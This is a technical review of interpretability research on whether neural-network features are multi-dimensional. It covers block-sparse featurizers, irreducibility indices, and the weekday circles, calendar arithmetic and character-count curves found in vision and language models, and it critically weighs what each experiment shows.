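The terms are the bits needed to encode the list of active blocks, their coordinates $z$, the remaining error $r$, and the dictionary $D$, whose bits are shared over $N$ activations. Blocks make the list much shorter. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

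They applied this to the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta trained on unlabelled images. They allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance because classification and segmentation still worked almost as well at that level. For the Grassmannian variant, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

This is moderate evidence for blocks. For the vanilla variant, the best block size was 1, 2 or 3 depending on the setting, and blocks had no advantage where it was 1. The best size also fell as the number of blocks grew, so it depends on the dictionary as well as the concepts. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

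### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Gorton later used an SAE to find detectors for orientations that no neuron covered. Fel and colleagues found that a single 16-dimensional block responds to curves at every orientation, so it covers the range that is otherwise split across many neurons and SAE latents.

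They then generated curves at all angles and split the block's output into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three harmonics contained 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which could explain why some neurons respond twice per turn.

To test whether the higher harmonics were an artefact, the team fed the block an input with only the first harmonic plus noise. Each higher harmonic then received about 0.04 per cent of the variance, so neither noise nor the block had created them. In an undated post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. A simpler explanation, which the noise test doesn't exclude, is that they come from a ring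 of ordinary curve detectors. Each detector responds only to a narrow range of angles, so its response is shaped like a narrow bump, which is a sum of many harmonics, including the second and third.

### Are most visual concepts two- to four-dimensional?

The post also claims that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. The evidence is the stable rank of the blocks in DINOv3. If $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_b$ are the variances of a block's coordinates along their principal components, then

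$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_b}{\lambda_1}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $b$ if the variance is equal in every direction. (An appendix to the paper applies the measure to the covariance matrix, which would replace each variance with its square. Variances of 1, ½ and ½ give 2 by the formula above and 1.5 if they are squared.) Blocks with 16 available dimensions had a stable rank that averaged about 3 and rarely exceeded 4.

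The effective rank gives a very different answer for the same blocks. It is the exponential of the entropy that Schulte and Rügamer used, computed here for a single block. In the vanilla and Grassmannian variants with 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was roughly 10, or about 60 to 66 per cent of the block size. Both numbers can be right, because the stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. For example, a block with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.13 in each of 15 others has a stable rank of about 3 and an effective rank of about 11. The weak directions may still give a manifold its curved shape.

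Both measures differ from the intrinsic dimension. When only the curve's angle changes, the InceptionV1 block's output has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone determines each point. If each harmonic traces a round loop, the output's stable rank is about 3.4, and its first three harmonics alone span six dimensions. A finding of "two to four dimensions" is therefore compatible with many concepts being one-dimensional curves.

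A block may also contain several concepts. An active block takes up one of the $k$ places however many of its dimensions the input uses, so training favours putting features that often occur together into the same block. Three one-dimensional features of equal variance in one block would give a stable rank of 3 if they vary independently. Features that never occur together can also share a block. One DINOv3 block represents a rabbit's face, with the nose and the eyes in different regions. Separate nose and eye features would look similar, and distinguishing the two cases requires a test of irreducibility, which checks that a feature doesn't break down into simpler parts.

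Splitting is the opposite error, in which one block contains only part of a concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. When they removed blocks to test their effects, they found that most features were spread over several blocks and that they had to remove quite a few at once. They report this briefly and with few numbers, but the result makes it doubtful that one block corresponds to one concept in real models.

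The blocks represent meaningful properties. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks that followed the lighting. The norm of one block closely tracked brightness on all twelve objects. But a norm is a single number, so this match is not evidence that brightness has several dimensions. In SDXL, an image generator, setting one block to different values produced pretzels of different shapes, so variation inside a block can affect the output.

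The stable-rank result shows that variance within DINOv3 blocks is concentrated in a few directions, but usually not in just one. It doesn't establish how many dimensions a visual concept has, and Fel and colleagues don't present their number as final.

### Regions with local axes

Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) divide activation space into regions instead of splitting each activation into a sum of concepts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this older statistical method to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. An activation in region $j$ has the form

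$$x = \mu_j + W_j z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_j$ are its local axes, $z$ is a short list of normally distributed coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The team trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each.

Some regions cover a broad theme, such as film genres, and others cover a single word, such as "National", in different contexts. Larger concepts seem to extend over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, according to a language model.

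The local axes contain information that the centres lack. On a benchmark for locating the variables a model uses, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the local axes for a variable that points to the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question, though the centres alone were enough to isolate a city's continent, country and language in Gemma. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than using SAE latents in most settings, but prompting worked better still.

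MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region, so it can't separate concepts that add together. Like an SAE that stores points, it needs a region for every combination of positions. On the 128 synthetic concepts, Fel and colleagues measured an $R^2$ of 0.38 for MFA, which rose to 0.88 when they let several of its learned subspaces add up. The synthetic data follow the additive model that BSFs assume, so these scores don't show which assumption fits language models better. Even if MFA's does, a group of neighbouring regions is not necessarily the manifold of one concept.

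### Latents that are quadratic

Bilinear autoencoders can describe some curved shapes directly. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) define each latent as a product of two linear readings of the activation:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x).$$

A weighted sum of such latents is a quadratic function, and the points where it has a fixed value can form a sphere, a cone or a paraboloid. For example, $(u^\top x)^2 + (v^\top x)^2$ is constant on a circle around the origin in the plane of $u$ and $v$. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the product of every pair of coordinates instead of the coordinates.

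Dooms and Gauderis looked for manifolds in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They combined latents that interact during reconstruction, extracted the three main directions of each combination, and projected activations onto them. One plot shows an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. They inspected about 50 candidates and say they displayed the most interesting ones, though they also show random latents in an appendix. Most concepts looked linear, and roughly half had some additional nonlinear structure.

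The plots include only the quarter of activations with the strongest responses. Leaving out weak responses could empty the middle of a cloud and make it look like a ring, just as removing the greys from a set of colours could leave a ring of hues.

The method assumes that quadratic functions capture the relevant structure. A quadratic latent has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it can't separate noon from midnight on a 24-hour circle centred on the origin, although the projected activations still differ. It also can't describe a helix, such as the one on which some language models place integers, because any polynomial that is zero everywhere on a helix is also zero on the whole cylinder around it.

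Neither study shows how many dimensions a concept in a language model has. Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of local axes at ten for every region, partly to keep training manageable, and Dooms and Gauderis extracted three directions from each combination. Fel and colleagues mention two other recent methods that learn multi-dimensional units in language models, SMixAE and a subspace-aware SAE by Dalili and Mahdavi. They tested SMixAE only on the synthetic concepts, where its $R^2$ rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after they allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks by norm for each input. They suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly, since concepts there may be hierarchical or change over the course of a text.

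## How can a truly multi-dimensional feature be told from a bundle of simpler ones?

A cluster of SAE latents, or a block, may hold one concept that needs several dimensions, or several simpler features that happen to share the space, such as seven separate weekdays. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that distinguishes these cases and two scores for applying it to activations.

### When is a feature reducible?

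The definition treats a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a point in a few dimensions to every input on which the feature is active. Many inputs then give a cloud of points with some probability distribution $p$. A researcher may rotate the cloud with a matrix $R$, shift it by a constant $c$, and split the new coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$:

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

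The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and split makes the distribution either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the two parts are independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

It is a mixture if some of the points lie in a flat set of lower dimension and the rest lie elsewhere:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ fixes $b$ at zero for a share $w$ of the points, and $q$ is the distribution of the remaining points. If no combination of rotation and shift gives either form, the feature is irreducible.

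Latitude and longitude are separable if they vary independently across places, even though every place has both. Dog breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. The definition includes rotations because the axes of activation space are arbitrary. Two independent features stored along diagonal directions would look dependent in the original coordinates.

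### Two scores for real data

Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a cloud comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. It is zero if $a$ and $b$ are independent, so a low index means the feature is close to separable.

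The $\varepsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin flat band:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v\cdot f + c)^2\bigr]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ sets the band's orientation and the constant $c$ sets its position. The band's half-width is $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the middle of the band. Engels and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. A high mixture index means the feature is close to a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

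In two dimensions, a single angle describes the rotation, so the team tries 1,000 angles. At each one, it divides a square around the rescaled cloud into a 40-by-40 grid, counts the points in each cell, and computes the mutual information from the counts. To find the best band, it blurs the band's edges so that the share of points inside varies smoothly with $v$ and $c$, then adjusts both by gradient descent while sharpening the edges again.

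### Which shapes pass?

Take a uniform circle of radius 1. The root-mean-square distance from a line through the centre is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, so a band along that line has a half-width of 0.0707. It contains a share of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.0707) \approx 4.5\%$$

of the points. But the index is a maximum, and the centre is the worst place for the band. If the middle of the band is at distance $t$ from the centre, its half-width is $0.1\sqrt{1/2 + t^2}$. The band just reaches the rim when $t = 0.887$ and the half-width is 0.113. It then covers everything between 0.773 and 1, which contains

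$$\frac{\arccos(0.773)}{\pi} \approx 21.9\%$$

of the points. The share is almost five times as large, mainly because the circle runs nearly parallel to the band at the rim. The band is also 60 per cent wider there.

The table compares the circle with three other shapes in a plane, assuming unlimited, noise-free data. In the one-hot code, three equally common values are at the corners of a triangle.

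| Shape | Mixture index, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Separability index | Reducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 8% | 0 | Yes, separable |
| One-hot code with three values | 67% | 0.92 bits | Yes, a mixture |
| Uniform circle | 22% | Infinite | No |
| Seven equally common points on a circle | 29% | 1.95 bits | Yes, a mixture |

A Gaussian cloud is always separable, because rotating it to align its axes with the coordinate axes makes the coordinates independent. The one-hot code fails only the mixture test, because a band along one side of the triangle formed by its three points contains two of them.

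The last row matters for weekdays. A line through any two of the seven points contains two-sevenths of the distribution, so the feature is strictly a mixture under the definition. Yet its score hardly differs from that of a continuous circle when $\varepsilon = 0.1$: seven separate points score 29 per cent and the circle scores 22. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the circle would drop to 7 per cent, while the seven points would stay at 29 only if the noise were small enough for each point to fit inside the narrower band.

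No threshold on the mixture index separates reducible features from irreducible ones. Engels and colleagues judged one synthetic point cloud with an index of 17.84 per cent unlikely to be a mixture, and another with an index of 25.90 per cent likely to be one. A perfect circle has an index about halfway between these two values.

The separability index is also sensitive to noise and binning. On a circle without noise, $a$ determines $b$ up to its sign, so the mutual information is infinite. The estimate on the team's grid is about 2.5 bits, and halving the cell width would add about 1 bit. Noise of a tenth of the radius in each coordinate lowers the estimate to about 1 bit.

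Small samples, by contrast, inflate the index. With 1,000 points from a Gaussian cloud, most occupied cells contain only one or two points, and the counts make the coordinates look related when they aren't. A rough calculation gives an index of about 0.7 bits, compared with 0.1 for 10,000 points and a true value of zero. The index is therefore comparable only between clouds with similar numbers of points. The clouds for different clusters of SAE latents can differ a lot in this respect, because each contains only the activations on which at least one latent in its cluster fires.

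### How did GPT-2's clusters rank?

Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 clusters they had formed from GPT-2's SAE latents. They projected each cluster's reconstructed activations onto four planes, spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. They then averaged each index over the planes and ranked the clusters by $(1 - M_\varepsilon) \times S$.

The three circles already found by eye ranked 9th (weekdays), 28th (months) and 15th (years of the twentieth century). A second ranking, which gives each cluster the smaller of its ranks in two separate lists, one per index, placed the same clusters 8th, 105th and 12th.

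The scores contain information, since random ranks would put all three clusters in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 times. But at least 25 of the top 28 clusters are something else, and many high scorers have no known meaning. In a few of them, such as the clusters for "such" and "B", the points seem to be arranged partly by the next token. The ranking also depends heavily on a choice that the definition doesn't settle, which moved the months from 28th to 105th. The ranking is useful for deciding which clusters to look at first, but a high rank is weak evidence that a cluster is irreducible.

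Scoring only planes causes two further problems. A circle in components 2 and 3 appears in full in only one of the four planes, so averaging the scores obscures it. More seriously, projecting onto a plane can make a mixture look irreducible. Suppose each weekday has its own direction in a seven-dimensional space. A band that excludes one day contains the other six, so the mixture index is 86 per cent. If neighbouring days have slightly more similar directions than distant ones, the first two principal components capture that pattern, and the seven points project to a heptagon. The index in that plane is only 29 per cent. Correlations in text could easily cause this slight similarity.

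Dependence can also come from the text rather than the model. Suppose a model stores latitude and longitude along two separate directions and never combines them. Cities cluster along coastlines, so in ordinary text longitude helps predict latitude, and the separability index would be well above zero. If researchers instead sampled places evenly from a rectangle on the map, the index would fall to zero for the same model. The index can also miss a truly multi-dimensional feature. A model might use two coordinates together in every computation, but if their values have a Gaussian distribution, the feature counts as separable.

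Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered another based on interventions. Let $P$ project activations onto a subspace, let $M$ be the rest of the network, and let $h$ read off its answer. The subspace represents the relevant quantity if, for every pair of prompts with activations $x$ and $x'$,

$$h\bigl(M((I-P)\,x + P\,x')\bigr) = h\bigl(M(x')\bigr).$$

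In words, replacing only the part of $x$ inside the subspace changes the answer to that of the other prompt. The representation is multi-dimensional if no single direction can do this. The two definitions can disagree. For example, seven weekdays in one plane are a mixture by the statistical definition, but two-dimensional by the causal one if the model needs both coordinates to tell them apart. The team preferred the statistical definition because the causal one requires a chosen set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for features without labels.

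### Replacing one weekday with another

They used interventions to test the circles they had found. The prompts asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday, or which month is four months from January. Seven starting days and seven durations gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and twelve durations gave 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
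| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get 7 and 12 answers right on average. GPT-2 has clear circles for both concepts but can't do either task, so a circle in a model's activations is no evidence that the model can calculate with it.

For Mistral and Llama, the team took the activations at the token of the starting day, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from those components to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the plane contains the information needed for the answer, the answer should change as though the prompt had named the other day. They tried all six other days for every weekday prompt and all eleven other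 months for every month prompt, which made 294 and 1,584 interventions at each layer.

In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, probably because the rest still carried the original day. The effect weakened after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

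The plane found by clustering SAE latents in Mistral also worked. At layer 8, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one averaged $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. Negative values mean that the model preferred the new answer. When the team applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave $-2.32$, but the fitted plane gave 0.03, which means it had no effect. This suggests that the fitted plane, unlike the SAE plane, depended on details of one layer.

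They also moved activations at layer 5 of Mistral to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle and much less on the distance from the centre, as the earlier account of a circle whose radius represents intensity would predict.

These experiments show, as no index can, that the plane carries the starting day and that later layers read it from there. They don't show that the feature is irreducible. If the model had seven separate weekday features with directions spread around one plane, moving an activation from Monday's position to Thursday's would switch one feature off and another on, and the answer would change just as it would with a single circular feature. Two independent features could also produce this result if the task needs both, because swapping the activations in their shared plane would swap both features together.

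### Does the model calculate with the circle?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by adding the numbers in base 10 and then converting the sum to a month or a day. For example, it computes six months after August as $6 + 8 = 14$, then converts 14 to February. It does not use the rotation that a circle would suggest, such as adding three days to Wednesday by turning three-sevenths of the way around.

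The team learned subspaces that hold the starting value, the offset and the answer, and tested each by swapping its contents between prompts. Just before the MLP at layer 18, they could swap the starting value or the offset at the final token with over 95 per cent accuracy. After this MLP, the inputs were no longer cleanly separable, but they could swap the answer instead. The circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

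Copying sums between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output the sum before conversion, such as 14, in over 60 per cent of cases (counting outputs that were exactly 100 too large). The model therefore still represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both mean September. It also computed the correct sum for many questions that it answered incorrectly, so its mistakes often came from the conversion.

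The model also represents the sum on circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, match decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Twenty-eight neurons in the layer-18 MLP compute the sum. This result is compatible with the interventions on Llama 3 8B and Mistral, because the calendar circle can carry the starting month into the calculation even if the calculation isn't a rotation of that circle.

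It is also unclear whether the decimal circles are enough on their own. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums as high as 96, on which Llama-3.1-8B was only 36.3 per cent accurate. They then fine-tuned the model with no feedback on its answers, rewarding it only for arranging the starting month and the offset on cleaner circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

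The cleaner circles alone did not fix the arithmetic. When Todd and colleagues copied the cleaned-up coordinates into the original model, accuracy reached only 37.3 per cent, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. So training towards the shape also changed something outside it, and the improvement depended on that change. Seeing accuracy improve along with a shape is therefore much weaker evidence than seeing what happens when only the shape is changed.

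### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A continuous circle and seven separate features predict the same result at the seven days, so a test has to use points between the days to distinguish them.

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing along the sides. To look for values in between, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. One of the Mistral clusters also had a point for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, though this could be one more separate state.

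Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, their main model, clock times shifted the weekdays in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

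An intervention then found no sign that the model uses the small shift. The team gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured which hour it predicted. Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the circle's plane, changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The model therefore represents the time of day along that direction rather than on the weekday circle.

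Points between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through an even split to the reverse. As the stated confidence dropped, the activations moved towards the centre, and at the even split their average distance from it was 21 to 27 per cent smaller. They stayed close to the line for one of the two days and didn't spread along the arc between the days. Averaging the two groups would have produced a point midway between the days, where there were hardly any activations. Any study that works only with averages runs this risk.

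The activations in natural text look more continuous until most of the effect of the preceding text is removed. Across tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for a single day were spread over about 0.65 of the circle's radius, almost as far as the distance to the next day. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together, and subtracting this shared shift reduced the spread to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters.

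They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest along seven spokes, one for each day, and stronger between them. Earlier work had found that networks respond weakly to small changes near naturally occurring activations, so this pattern suggests that activations on the arcs between the spokes rarely occur naturally. This is the weakest evidence in the case, because the model's output scores for the weekday names account for much of the pattern, and the team accepts that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

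Together, these results make seven states arranged in a circle more likely than a continuous ring. If each day lies on its own ray from the centre, some rotation puts one of the rays along a coordinate axis, and the distribution is a mixture. The best-known example of an irreducible feature would then be reducible under the strict definition, although Gupta and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Its circular arrangement would still be meaningful, with similar days close together. Weekdays are an easy case for this argument because there are only seven of them, and the same experiments on temperature or colour could well give a different result.

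### Steering along a fitted curve

Other experiments compare routes between concept values. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through each answer's average activations at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and another curve through the model's average output probabilities. They then compared distances between pairs of answers.

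| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved activations from one value to another in 50 steps. Moving along the curve shifted probability through neighbouring values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours when the path was a straight line, and sometimes went to unrelated words.

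This is good evidence that the order of the values around the curve matters for the output, but weaker evidence that the points between the averages mean anything. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the output almost directly. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts but steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and switched quickly in between.

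The route between two averages also depends on the fitting method. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) compared the labelled curve with paths learned from the cloud of activations without labels. For the months of the year, the learned path was shorter than the labelled curve and scored better on a measure of the steered outputs. If two different curves both give orderly outputs, we can't tell from the outputs which one the model uses.

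The smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues saw when steering between neighbouring averages have a similar limitation, because a blend of two separate features can also shift probability smoothly from one answer to the other. Their tasks included naming a colour from its hex code and describing a temperature in words. Temperature permits a sharper test than weekdays because prompts can state the values in between. If the midpoint between the averages for 10 and 20 degrees produced the same outputs as prompts about 15 degrees, rather than a mixture of the outputs for 10 and 20, a continuous representation would be the better explanation.

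### A curve for counting characters

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

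The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components contain 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction, because a strongly curved representation can also allow a good linear readout.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. Removing it from an early layer substantially increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They also took a prompt with 42 characters in its last line and replaced the count within the subspace:

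$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$, restricted to the six dimensions. Making this change at the last two tokens in three early layers altered whether the model broke the line. The subspace therefore encodes the count, and the effect is specific to the behaviour that depends on the count.

They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset. The match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain. This is a stronger result than a successful swap because it specifies an operation on the whole curve.

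The count can also be described by ten sparse features, each active over a range of counts. Together they reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Usually two or three are active at once, and their strengths locate the count between them. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten features as two valid views of the same object. The swap can't show which is right, because $\mu_c$ is a natural value for every $c$ and both descriptions predict the same result. Neighbouring features overlap and their strengths depend on each other, so they aren't a simple bundle under the definition. But nobody has reported the separability and mixture indices for this curve, and a test limited to planes would miss most of its six dimensions.

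Todd and colleagues applied their training method to the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding the model only for arranging its character counts on an ideal helix. This reduced the average error in its line-break positions from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. The helix therefore contains useful information about the task, but as with the months, this doesn't establish that the model needs the helix itself.
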